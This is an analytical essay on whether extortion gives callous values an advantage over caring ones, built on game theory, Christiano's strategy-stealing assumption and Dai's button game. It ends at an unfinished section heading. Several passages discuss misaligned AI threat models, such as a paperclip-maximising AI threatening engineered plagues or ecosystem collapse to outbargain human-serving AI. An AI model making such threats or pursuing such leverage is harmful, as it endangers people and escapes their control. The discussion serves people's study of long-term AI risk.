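# Extortion and the Survival of Values: Do Agents Who Care About What Others Can Harm Lose Out?

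## Threats, extortion and competition between values

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening to make someone worse off than if the threatener had simply pursued its own interests. Some writers on ethics and the long-term future argue that extortion works better against some values than others. An extorter can threaten to harm strangers or destroy something irreplaceable to pressure an agent who cares about them, but these threats don't work on callous agents, who are indifferent to the suffering or loss of others. If the argument is right, callous agents could slowly take resources from agents who care, and over a long future callous values could dominate.

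Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
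| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A threatener says it will do something another party dislikes unless that party meets a demand. Alice does not want to carry out her threat, because pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If she pressed it, both she and Bob would be poorer than if she had never made the threat. Bob would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000 if those are his only choices. Whether he should refuse anyway depends on what Alice expects him to do and whether she can commit herself to pressing the button.

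Bob loses twenty times as much as Alice does. An agent's vulnerability, or extortability, is roughly how much others can harm what it cares about, relative to what they lose by doing so.

### Extortion, trade and retaliation

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out the conditions for extortion, all of which Alice's button meets. The threatener must prefer the target's surrender to every other outcome, or the threat has no point. The target must find surrender worse than the default, which is what would happen without any threat. Carrying out the threat must be worse than the default for both of them, and worse for the threatener than backing down.

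Payoffs alone, though, don't distinguish Alice from an honest business partner. Baumann observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. If Alice presses the button, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. Compared with that outcome, a payment of $1,000 leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off. They would make the same gains if Alice really had $9,500, Bob really had nothing, and they ran a joint venture yielding $10,500, of which Alice took $1,500 and Bob $9,000, yet nobody would call that venture extortion.

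Trade and extortion differ in where the two parties would have stood without the proposal. Baumann therefore defines the terms relative to a default option, which might be whatever an agent would have done if it were maximizing its own utility. In trade, both parties change what they do and end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one party threatens to push the other below the default unless it hands something over, and carrying out the threat would usually leave the threatener worse off too.

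Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it responds to a harmful act by the other party. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Alice's attack now costs her $2,500 and costs Bob $11,000 (Baumann lets his balance go negative), so the damage she can do per dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40. Baumann thinks people condemn extortion and tolerate proportionate retaliation for practical reasons, since extortion makes most agents worse off, while the prospect of retaliation can keep them cooperating.

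### The baseline problem

All of this depends on the default, which philosophers and lawyers usually call the baseline and have struggled to define. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a conditional threat and an ordinary offer have the same logical form: the speaker will bring something about if and only if the listener does a certain thing. A robber who says "your money or your life" to a passer-by is making a threat, because the passer-by would normally keep both. The same proposal from a drug company to a dying patient might be a life-saving offer, because the patient would normally die.

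Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what would "normally" happen, and Robert Nozick showed in an influential 1969 essay that "normally" has at least two meanings. In his example, a slave-owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes the statistical baseline, what usually happens, from the moral baseline, what ought to happen. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave is usually beaten, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because the slave ought not to be beaten. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide every case, but that goes too far. Workers would like to be paid without working, so on Gorr's view an employer who says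 that shirkers will lose their jobs is coercing them.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, offers a purely factual test from contract law. Under this test, a threat is contrived if the threatener would not have taken the threatened action if making threats had been impossible. Otherwise it is only a warning, which gives both sides a chance to agree on something better. The main illustration is the 2012 US Supreme Court ruling on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to withdraw existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the programme. Almost nobody in Congress wanted to abolish Medicaid, so that threat was contrived, and the Court struck it down. Congress could still withhold the new money from those states, because it would never have offered that money without the expansion.

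Alice's threat to press the button is contrived on this test, because she would never press it if she could not first use it to demand money. The economist Thomas Schelling used a simpler definition, which counted a statement as a warning if the speaker already had an interest in the action just before speaking. Alice could meet that definition by first betting a friend $600 that she will press the button. Her threat would still be contrived on Elhauge's test, because she would not have made the bet without the prospect of Bob's money.

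Even so, the answer depends on what would have happened by default, which nobody can observe and each side has reason to misdescribe. Armstrong's examples are disputes about the default itself. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans assumed a default in which Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union assumed one in which a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. A negotiator who claims to have no control over an angry army is trying to make its attack look like part of the default. Baumann adds laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would by default walk past, the punishment is technically extortion, yet most people benefit from such laws and regard them as legitimate.

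Another way to distinguish extortion from trade, based on reputation, appears in the discussion beneath *Implicit extortion*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Being expected to pay makes a person worse off when dealing with extorters and better off when dealing with trading partners. Bob would gain if Alice were sure that he never pays, but a shopper gains nothing if every shopkeeper knows that he never buys. This test needs no baseline, although it still requires a judgement about how others would have behaved if they had expected something else.

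### Final values, disagreement points and leverage

Bob in the example cares only about money, but the argument about callous values concerns people who hold other things as final values, meaning they want them for their own sake and not as a means to something else. A collector who wants to own as many books as possible values books finally, while a student who wants to be well read values them as a means. A student who loses a library can borrow the books elsewhere, but the collector can't make up the loss that way, which is one reason threats against final values are effective.

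Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe the most relevant case in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will then spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

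How much Alice can get depends on what happens if she and the other side fail to agree, which is called the disagreement point. When a buyer and a seller cannot settle on the price of a house, for example, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. The disagreement point need not be peaceful. In Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, each side chooses a fallback strategy in case talks collapse, and the two fallbacks together determine the disagreement point.

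Leverage is the ability to improve one's share by making the other side's disagreement point worse. If Alice can commit to pressing the button, she lowers Bob's disagreement point from $10,000 to nothing and her own by only $500. Bargaining theory can be used to calculate how much that difference is worth to her.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

One reason to doubt that threats and extortion favour callous values is that a strategy that works for one group should also work for another. The idea has a precedent in the theory of board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary move and then use that strategy too.

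Jessica Taylor proved a related result for many players in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total of one among the players according to those actions and perhaps some fact that nobody knows in advance. No share can be negative. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor showed that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above one, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average if it knows how the other players choose their actions.

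The proof works as follows when 75 players face 25 opponents. The 75 divide into three groups of 25, and each group independently picks its actions by the same method as the opponents. The rules treat all four groups alike, so each expects an equal share, and the opponents can expect no more than a quarter. The guaranteed share rises in steps as the coalition grows. A coalition with 65% of the players falls short of two thirds, so it is guaranteed only half, and a commenter on Taylor's post found games in which coalitions just below two thirds can get no more than half. Taylor also saw a practical difficulty in copying a rival's method, because good actions depend on circumstances such as a player's location, and it is unclear how to adapt the method to a different position.

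In 2019 Christiano applied this reasoning to a contest between humans and AI systems that do not share human values. If humans and the AI systems on their side control 99% of all resources and the other AI systems control 1%, the majority can split into 99 blocs of 1%, each copying whatever the minority does to gain influence. The majority should then end up, on average, with 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano called the premise that any strategy for gaining influence is equally open to an equally large group with different values the strategy-stealing assumption. He also listed eleven ways it might fail.

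Extortion challenges the symmetry in Taylor's theorem. Alice can threaten Bob through the animals, but Bob cannot threaten her the same way, because she does not care what happens to them and he would hate to harm them. He can look for something she does care about, as he did with his own button, and then what matters is how much each must give up to hurt the other. Taylor's theorem also concerns shares of a fixed total, but carrying out a threat shrinks the total. When Alice presses her button, she loses $500 and the money in the game falls from $20,000 to $9,500, but her share rises from half to all of it.

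Christiano drew a more reassuring conclusion in *Implicit extortion*. The essay describes a manipulator who makes no explicit threats but harms the target whenever it fails to act as the manipulator wants, until it learns to comply. In his example, the manipulator asks for $100 ten times, and the target pays nine times and refuses once to see what happens. Punishing the refusal costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150, but the manipulator still gains $400 overall. Christiano thought that such conflict wastes resources but that its effects on which values win should cancel out in the long run, because every agent can engage in it. After a reader objected, he weakened this to saying that it does not seem to have a big effect. The argument that every agent can make threats is good if all agents have about as much to lose from them, but the case that callous values have an advantage starts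 by denying this.

### The claim in three steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has put the general question in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025): do good values have inherent disadvantages in competition with other value systems? The argument from extortion gives one reason to answer yes, and it needs three claims:

1. Some values are easier to threaten than others.
2. The agents who hold those values get worse bargains because of it.
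3. Worse bargains shrink those values' share of resources or of adherents over time.

Someone can consistently accept any of these claims and reject the next. Bob's concern for animals may make him an easy target, but he may still keep all his money if everyone knows that he never pays. Or he may pay Alice $1,000, which cuts his share of the money from 50% to 45%, and face no more demands from her. His values will dwindle only if the demands recur or the initial loss grows.

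The decline could come about in several ways. Most directly, people who keep paying have less to invest, spend on their cause or pass on to successors, so their values could decline without anyone changing their mind. Armstrong imagines photographers who catch adulterous couples in their pictures and charge to suppress the pictures. If photographers who avoid the places where couples meet cannot make a living, they change jobs, and only those who go there remain in the trade.

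People may also copy the outlook of whoever seems to prosper, in which case a caring value could lose adherents faster than its adherents lose money.

The last is to deliberately change one's own values. An agent who notices that a particular concern keeps attracting threats could try to stop caring, or could raise children who do not share it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar case, in which the US federal government put heavy pressure on the Mormon Church to end polygamy. The Church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice they first gave up under pressure. Whether that pressure was extortion or ordinary law enforcement again depends on the baseline. The same passage mentions the countries that abolished slave trading under pressure from Britain, where coercion spread a more caring value at the expense of a callous one.

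## The argument that a reckless minority can outbargain a caring majority

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano argued that a majority can usually keep its share of influence by copying whatever a minority does, then looked for strategies it could not copy. He treated copying as the normal case because much influence comes from resources, and different groups can gather resources by much the same methods. For example, an AI that serves humans can make money exactly as a rival AI does and send the profits to a different bank account. He also expected groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise some change would benefit everyone, though he warned that bargaining might fail.

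Three of his eleven exceptions, which he called human fragility, value-sensitive bargaining and recklessness, turn on what each side can bear to lose.

### Plagues and ultimatums

Suppose one AI wants only to make paperclips, a stock AI safety example of a goal humans find worthless, while another acts for a group of people. The second AI wants to keep those people alive, both because they want to live and because they may need time to work out what they want and tell it. The paperclip maker can therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on, and nobody can threaten it with a plague in return. Christiano traced this weakness to how the second AI's values are defined. "Do what this human wants" is a simple goal only while the human is there to consult, so an agent with that goal must also protect the human.

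Humans could also have the advantage. Christiano noted that machines rely on complex infrastructure, which may be more or less of a liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. The humans' AI could threaten power stations and chip factories, much as Bob answered Alice's button with one of his own. As a last resort, it could put some people into storage and revive them later. Christiano thought that this would work, that most people would be very unhappy with a world that needed it, and that such a world will almost certainly not come about.

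Value-sensitive bargaining starts from the idea that powerful agents probably won't divide up the universe and ignore one another. They may trade, fight, or care about what others do with their shares. Christiano imagined a world in which 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly, and the X-agents cannot make the same threat.

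Suppose each side values the world in proportion to its own share, and the Y-agents can bind themselves to do what they threaten. Without the threat, the Y-agents get 1% of the world. With it, they get 50% if the X-agents give in and nothing if the X-agents refuse, so the threat is worth making if the Y-agents think it has more than a 2% chance of working. If the X-agents threatened to destroy the world unless they got the last 1%, they would gain 1% if the threat worked and lose their 99% if it failed, so they would need to be more than 99% sure of success.

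The majority also can't split into blocs that each copy the minority, as the majority does in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. A bloc with 1% of the resources still wants X to flourish everywhere, so it has 99 to lose, not just its own 1. And if all hundred groups demanded half the world, their demands would add up to fifty worlds.

The Y-agents in the example need not be cruel or selfish. They might want to fill their half with nature reserves. But their threat is tempting only if they care little about what the X-agents have. Suppose they value a share of the world in the X-agents' hands half as much as the same share in their own. Doing nothing is then worth 50.5 to them and an even split 75, so they would need about a 67% chance of success to justify risking everything. If they placed no value on the X-agents' share, they would need only a 2% chance.

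Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal. He was less worried about recklessness. Agents who don't mind whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents can't copy, including commitments that help in bargaining but risk sacrificing part of the universe. He doubted this matters much, because killing everyone on purpose seems much easier than doing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to do it on purpose, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to make accidents the main danger. He added that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong.

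His reasoning works better for accidents than for bargaining. He was reassured about recklessness because destroying the world on purpose is comparatively easy, but if so, an ultimatum like the Y-agents' is also easier to back up, which makes that example more worrying. He still concluded that strategy-stealing, though not strictly true, is a good enough approximation to act on, partly because a majority that can stop a minority doesn't need to copy it.

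### A game with a button

In early April 2026 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, described the problem as a game simple enough to solve by hand. A and B compete, and at most one can win. B cares only about its own victory. A would prefer to win, but thinks a world in which B wins is two thirds as good as one in which A does.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
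|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has a button that ends the game. If A presses it, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose, which represents ruin. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same options, but pressing now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

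Backward induction solves a game like this by working out the last decision first and using the answer to settle the one before it. Suppose the button has reached B. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B presses.

A can foresee this. If A passes the button, B has a 60% chance of winning, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing it first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once, and B wins without pressing the button. If A could count on B to pass, A would pass as well and expect 2.5.

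If the only change is that A gets 0 instead of 2 from B's victory, B still presses if the button arrives. Surrendering and passing are now both worth 0 to A, while pressing is still worth 1.8. A therefore presses, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruin.

The same method settles the two remaining cases, in which B values a rival's victory at 2. Below, "caring" players value a rival's victory at 2 and "callous" players value it at 0.

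| A (moves first) | B | What happens | A wins | B wins | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Callous | A surrenders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Callous | Callous | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Caring | Caring | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Callous | Caring | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Against any given opponent, a callous player in either seat wins at least as often as a caring one would. This advantage worries people who think callous values will spread. But a caring A, who moves first, would be making a mistake if it turned itself callous in order to win, because by its original values pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A caring B would gain by turning callous if A knew about the change. B expects 2.5 against a caring A, but A would surrender if it knew that B had turned callous, and B would get the full 3. Whenever a callous player moves first, there is a 40% chance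 that nobody wins.

Caring puts A at a disadvantage only past a threshold. A surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8, which is 60% of the value it places on its own. If A valued B's victory at 1.5, it would press the button just as a callous A does. A gives way because it fears ruin much more than defeat, while B finds them equally bad.

Someone can hold B's attitude for reasons that are not callous. A campaigner who believes the other side's victory would mean endless cruelty to animals might think that world no better than an empty one, and would then have B's numbers because they care so much. The opposite of A's temperament is closer to fanaticism than to indifference, and people can be fanatical about good causes as well as bad ones.

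It is also unclear whether B is extorting anything. B makes no demand, and pressing the button is B's best move once the button arrives. By Elhauge's test the danger is not contrived, because B would press even if nobody could make threats. If the button's chance of success were 45% instead of 60%, with A still caring and B still callous, pressing would be worth 1.35 to B and passing 1.5. B would then pass, and A, knowing this, would pass too. But B could extort A if it could bind itself at the start to press unless A surrenders. A would then choose between 2 for surrendering, 1.35 for pressing and 0.9 for passing, and would surrender again.

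The same commitment backfires against a callous A, which would get nothing by surrendering and so presses first. B then gets nothing instead of an even chance of winning. A sensible extorter would therefore make the commitment only against a caring opponent. This version supports the claim about callous values more directly than Dai's does, but it assumes that B can bind itself and A cannot.

### How close the real contest is to unit-sum

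Dai pointed out that his game breaks the unit-sum condition of Taylor's theorem, since pressing the button creates a 40% chance that nobody gets anything. He was puzzled that AI safety researchers, such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, relied so much on this condition when, in his view, it obviously doesn't hold in the world in general or in technological races in particular.

In 2019 Dai told Christiano that people seemed to use "strategy-stealing assumption" both for a claim about the world and for the project of making that claim true. Christiano replied that he had meant something to assume for the sake of argument, and agreed that the project could use a better name. In 2026 Greenblatt defended strategy-stealing in a narrower case, where researchers have almost completely solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He thought the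 contest would then be mostly unit-sum for people whose main concern is the long run, because they care chiefly about long-run resources, and the total is more or less fixed. Christiano had similarly argued in his essay that decisions today might bring space colonisation forward by decades, which matters little when astronomical events take millions of millennia. Unless people cause extinction, most of what they can change is how much weight each person's preferences carry.

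One of the few exceptions Greenblatt allowed was vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. This exception matters here because vacuum decay would be a button of the kind that Dai described. In a discussion of Carlsmith's 2025 talk, one commenter put the chance that agents in our universe could trigger something like it at about 40%. The same commenter put the chance that defending resources in space would be much easier than seizing them at roughly 80%. Easy defence would protect a star system from being seized, but it would help little against someone willing to destroy it.

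Dai replied to Greenblatt that large wars could also degrade much of what there is to win, and that the possibility of war breaks the unit-sum condition even if no war happens. The more altruistic side can't copy a rival that bargains by threatening mutual destruction. Greenblatt thought wasteful competition for space was possible but pretty unlikely, and that negotiation would be particularly easy given the values he expected the parties to have.

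Dai replied that he knew of no result, and had no intuition, suggesting that easy negotiation makes strategy-stealing work. Negotiation is easy in his game. Nobody takes a risk, and no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other. The cautious player still loses, because the other can credibly threaten to risk ruin.

Suppose the game is extended so that, if A passes, the two players can sign a binding agreement to hold a lottery before B acts. B will turn down any lottery that gives it less than a 60% chance of winning, since it can get that by pressing. A would accept almost any lottery, because its alternative is worth only 1.2. If they settle on 60% for B, A expects 2.4, which is better than the 2 it gets by surrendering. The agreement removes the danger and gives A a 40% chance of winning, but B still does better than it would in the coin toss that two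 caring players would agree on. B would do better still if it could avoid negotiating, since A would then surrender.

So Greenblatt's reply does not answer Dai's theoretical point, though it could still be right about the future. In practice, the size of the advantage depends on how many parties can destroy things on a large scale, and how many of them would rather do that than lose. Greenblatt also said that he had not looked seriously into the separate question of whether rivals could gain a larger share of space by burning more resources, and that he might be totally wrong about it.

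### Losses that coordination can cure

That question led Dai to a second model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another by using up some of their property. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total used up. If A uses up a and B uses up b, A ends up with 0.5 − a + a/(a + b). Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero, and then setting a = b, gives a = 0.25. Each player therefore uses up half of its original property, gets half of the second galaxy, and finishes with 0.75. If both had used up only the same token amount, each would have finished with about 1.

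Greenblatt doubted that real colonisation would be so wasteful, because a tiny fraction of available resources might be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed. Another participant added that once probes travel at very nearly the speed of light, going slightly faster gives no meaningful advantage. Dai accepted that this was probably true of speed but thought sending more colony ships and warships would still help.

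Whoever is right about the physics, neither player has an advantage in the galaxy game, because each can copy the other perfectly, and both end up worse off as a result. The button game has a different problem. Carlsmith drew this distinction in his July 2025 talk and complained that people too often conflate the two. In a negative-sum dynamic, such as an arms race or the galaxy game, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. When strategy-stealing fails, as in the button game, good values are at a disadvantage even if nothing is wasted.

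The difference matters because it affects what can be done. Everyone in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so the remedy is coordination, for instance through credible and stable commitments, though that may be hard to achieve. Carlsmith contrasted this with agents he called locusts, whose only desire is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser and a utilitarian could agree not to burn a galaxy just to reach the next one slightly sooner, because both want to use the galaxy, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn it.

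Dai's button game contains both problems, depending on who is playing. When two callous players meet, A presses and both risk ruin. They would both prefer a binding lottery that gave A a 65% chance and B 35%, because A would then expect 1.95 instead of 1.8 and B 1.05 instead of nothing. Coordination could therefore make both better off. It can't do so when a caring A meets a callous B, because A surrenders, nothing is wasted, and B would lose by agreeing to any other arrangement.

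Extortion over a long period could involve both shared and conflicting interests. Carrying out a threat is a waste that both parties would rather avoid, so they have some shared interest in preventing it. They have no shared interest in changing the terms on which the target gives in, because the threatener gains from those terms.

In his talk, Carlsmith listed several ways in which good values might be easier to beat. Their holders may refuse to lie or steal, or be unwilling to use a winning strategy that involves suffering. He also listed unique vulnerabilities, such as the need to protect frail biological humans, which is essentially Christiano's point about fragility. He did not analyse threats, and he regarded locusts as the most worrying case.

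A member of the audience asked whether such arguments might also apply to bad agents, since they too have things they would hate to destroy. Carlsmith agreed that his framing was slightly unfair, because it let him choose the rival from all possible value systems. A rival that also refuses to lie gains no advantage from the good agent's honesty, and a rival with its own fragile humans to protect is vulnerable to the same threat of plague. He thought it would be very surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over good values. But the competitors that actually arise might never include the dangerous ones.

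## Which values are easiest to threaten, and how losses could add up

As Carlsmith's questioner pointed out, callous agents usually have something to lose too, so the case that they have an advantage depends on how much more other agents have to lose. That varies with several features of what an agent values, some of which have little to do with kindness.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann lists three conditions under which extortion works well. The threatener must stand to gain a lot compared with what it would lose by carrying out the threat. The target must have little to gain by refusing compared with what it could lose. And the threat must hurt the target much more than the threatener. Alice's button meets all three. She risks $500 to gain $1,000. Compared with paying, refusing saves Bob $1,000 if she backs down and loses him $9,000 if she presses the button. The button costs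 him twenty times as much as it costs her. The last two conditions depend on what the target cares about.

### What makes a value vulnerable

The most effective threats involve harm that takes few resources to cause. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their Forethought essay that, instead of mistreating animals, Alice could threaten to destroy something Bob values, or refuse to produce it when she could easily do so. They worry less about these threats because causing a specific harm generally gives the threatener more leverage for the same resources. One reason is that a threatener can keep creating suffering for as long as its resources last, but can't destroy more of a good thing than exists. The target also can't easily repair the damage. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, argues that causing suffering seems far easier than reducing the suffering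 that others cause.

How heavily an agent weighs bad things against good ones matters just as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that threateners spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can. Someone who weighs goods and bads equally would count 99 points of good and 1 of bad, so the future would lose 2% of its value. For someone who gives bads a hundred times as much weight, the bad would count for 100 points, and the total would be slightly below zero.

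An agent is also easier to threaten if it cares about what happens on other people's territory. Suppose Bob controls 99 planets and Alice controls one, which she uses for things he considers worthless. If he cares only about his own planets, she has to get past his defences to hurt him, but if he cares about suffering wherever it occurs, she can threaten to fill her own planet with it.

If a planet full of good things is worth 1 to Bob and a planet full of suffering is worth −*w*, he would give up as many as *w* planets to stop Alice from carrying out her threat. If he weighs goods and bads equally, *w* is 1 and he would give up at most one planet. If he weighs bads a hundred times as heavily, he would give up all 99. If he counts only pleasure, *w* is 0 and Alice's planet is useless as a threat. These are upper limits, and he might well bargain her down.

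When someone values one irreplaceable thing, such as a particular rainforest, a single threat can put all of that value at risk. They can't spread the risk or accept another forest as compensation, as someone who values forests in general could. But one forest is easier to guard than every planet where suffering might occur, and a threatener who burns it has nothing left to bargain with.

Baumann adds that the risk of extortion depends on how many people share a value and how powerful they are. An extorter who threatens something that many powerful agents care about may face retaliation from all of them, and may hold back if it shares the value itself. Holders of rare values lack this protection unless other people object to extortion regardless of its target. But Baumann thinks that spreading a value could also encourage extorters to target it over others, so it wouldn't necessarily make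 the value safer.

Finally, an extorter needs to know what the target fears most. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, applied this to the design of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). If such a system contained a complete description of human values and its designers had not made it immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it would be the worst outcome in that description. He suggested that early systems should not contain the parts of human values that pick out fates worse than death. If the people training a system labelled death and everything worse simply as "bad", the system would have no reason to give up more to avoid torture than to avoid death.

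### Six agents compared

These features don't all point the same way, as the following comparison of six simplified agents shows.

| Agent | Threat to destroy things | Threat to create bad things | Where a threatener can strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares mainly about preventing suffering | Weak, and it may even prefer an empty world | Very strong, with no obvious limit | Anywhere |
| Loves one unique ecosystem | Very strong, but usable only once | Weak | One place |
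| Counts only pleasure, anyone's | Strong, up to all the pleasure that would have existed | None | Anywhere pleasure could exist |
| Wants only paperclips | Strong, up to all the paperclips that would have existed | None | Anywhere paperclips could exist |
| Cares only about itself | Strong, through its own death or ruin | Strong, through its own pain | Its person and property |
| Wants only to expand | Strong, if anyone can destroy its territory | None | Its present and future territory |

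A hedonist who counts only pleasure and a paperclip maximiser are vulnerable to almost the same threats, although most people would find the hedonist far more sympathetic. Neither cares about suffering, so threats of cruelty don't work on them, but both have a great deal to lose if somebody threatens to destroy the world. A paperclip maximiser with 99% of all resources would be in the same position as the X-agents in Christiano's example, and a reckless minority could give it the same ultimatum.

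An agent that cares mainly about preventing suffering has nearly the opposite problem. It has a lot to fear from someone who can create suffering but little from someone who can only end the world. It might even press the button itself, like the campaigner against cruelty who would have B's numbers in Dai's game.

The purely selfish agent is harder to rank. It is as vulnerable to pain as anyone, but it cares only about its own, so a threatener has to be able to reach it physically. Threats to mistreat animals on a distant planet would not influence it. A selfish agent with good bodyguards may therefore be the least exposed of the six, while one with enemies close by could be highly exposed.

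Even an agent that values only expansion may be open to threats, though it seems the safest kind because it has nobody to protect and nothing irreplaceable. In a comment on Buhler's essay, Will Aldred questioned whether such agents are safe. He suggested that advanced civilisations that care about suffering might realise they would lose a race to settle space, and that some might respond by triggering vacuum decay, which no rival could stop. Aldred was describing an act, not a threat, but an agent prepared to do this could also demand concessions for holding back. This only works if physics allows vacuum decay, which he noted might not be possible in every universe.

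Callous agents are probably less vulnerable to extortion than caring ones, but they aren't immune. The difference may be large if cruelty is easy and destruction is hard, and it could reverse if anyone finds an easy way to destroy everything.

Callous agents can still be harmed, which may also be useful. Baumann suggests that keeping all agents vulnerable or risk-averse enough could deter them from making threats. He thinks the prospect of retaliation, for instance through the courts, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. A caring agent's ability to deter threats this way depends largely on whether it can retaliate without harming what it cares about. It could readily smash Alice's paperclips, but it would find it much harder to start a war in which bystanders suffered.

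### Executed threats and the structure of moral views

A moral view can have a lot to lose from threats without actually losing it. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which moral views do worst if threateners spend a small but meaningful fraction of future resources on carrying out threats. They measure outcomes against a "mostly-great" future, one with more than half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve, with extinction counted as zero.

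The answer depends on how the correct moral view adds up goods and bads. A bounded view puts a ceiling on how much any world can be worth. An unbounded view has no ceiling and might count twice as many happy lives as twice as good. Bounded views can combine goods and bads in two ways. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling. Separate aggregation applies a ceiling to the goods, scores the bads on their own scale, and adds the two scores.

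| Correct moral view | Prospects if some threats are carried out |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint, bads not weighted heavily | A mostly-great future seems likely |
| Bounded above, joint, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, separate, with a floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Unlikely, and worth zero at best |
| Bounded above, separate, with no floor or a much deeper one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction |
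| Unbounded above, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain |
| Unbounded above, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely |

Separate aggregation does so badly because it is extremely sensitive to small amounts of harm. An earlier essay in the Forethought series gives the example of a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars it could ever reach. Suppose one flourishing star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and the view treats goods and bads alike. Then one star system full of suffering is enough to get halfway to the floor. If someone carried out a threat in that system, the whole civilisation could be worth no more than half the maximum. With joint aggregation, one bad system among 10²² good ones would make almost no difference.

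An extorter could exploit this. Someone with the separate view would give up a great deal to stop that one system from being used for torture. They would also lose little by giving up resources, because with even 1% of the stars the goods would still be very close to the ceiling. Handing over the other 99% would therefore make sense by their own values, though it would leave them with a tiny share of the universe. A person with an unbounded view would give up far less for the same protection, unless they weighed bads very heavily, because each star they handed over would be as great a loss as the last.

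The row for unbounded views that don't weight bads heavily is uncertain for a different reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill think those views are hard to satisfy even without threats, because they require almost all resources to go to one particular purpose and gain less from compromise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that people with the correct view could lose most of their resources because they are less willing to make threats. This disadvantage is separate from being vulnerable to threats. Someone who never makes threats would lose nothing if they had nothing to fear from them, and someone who is easy to threaten might break even by threatening back. People who are both easy to threaten and unwilling to make threats are in the worst position, and the claim is strongest for them. But caring about consequences doesn't always make someone unwilling to make threats. A person who believes that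 enormous suffering is at stake might consider a threat justified.

MacAskill adds, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that some groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things that others regard as bad unless they receive more resources. Self-modification would reduce what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. If Alice came to enjoy mistreating animals, she would lose nothing by doing it. Similarly, she could give herself a reason to press the button by betting that she would.

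Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats. They don't estimate how much anyone would lose, and they say they haven't looked into threats in depth. There is very little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers worry that learning about threats could make them more likely.

### Charging the future for a stable climate

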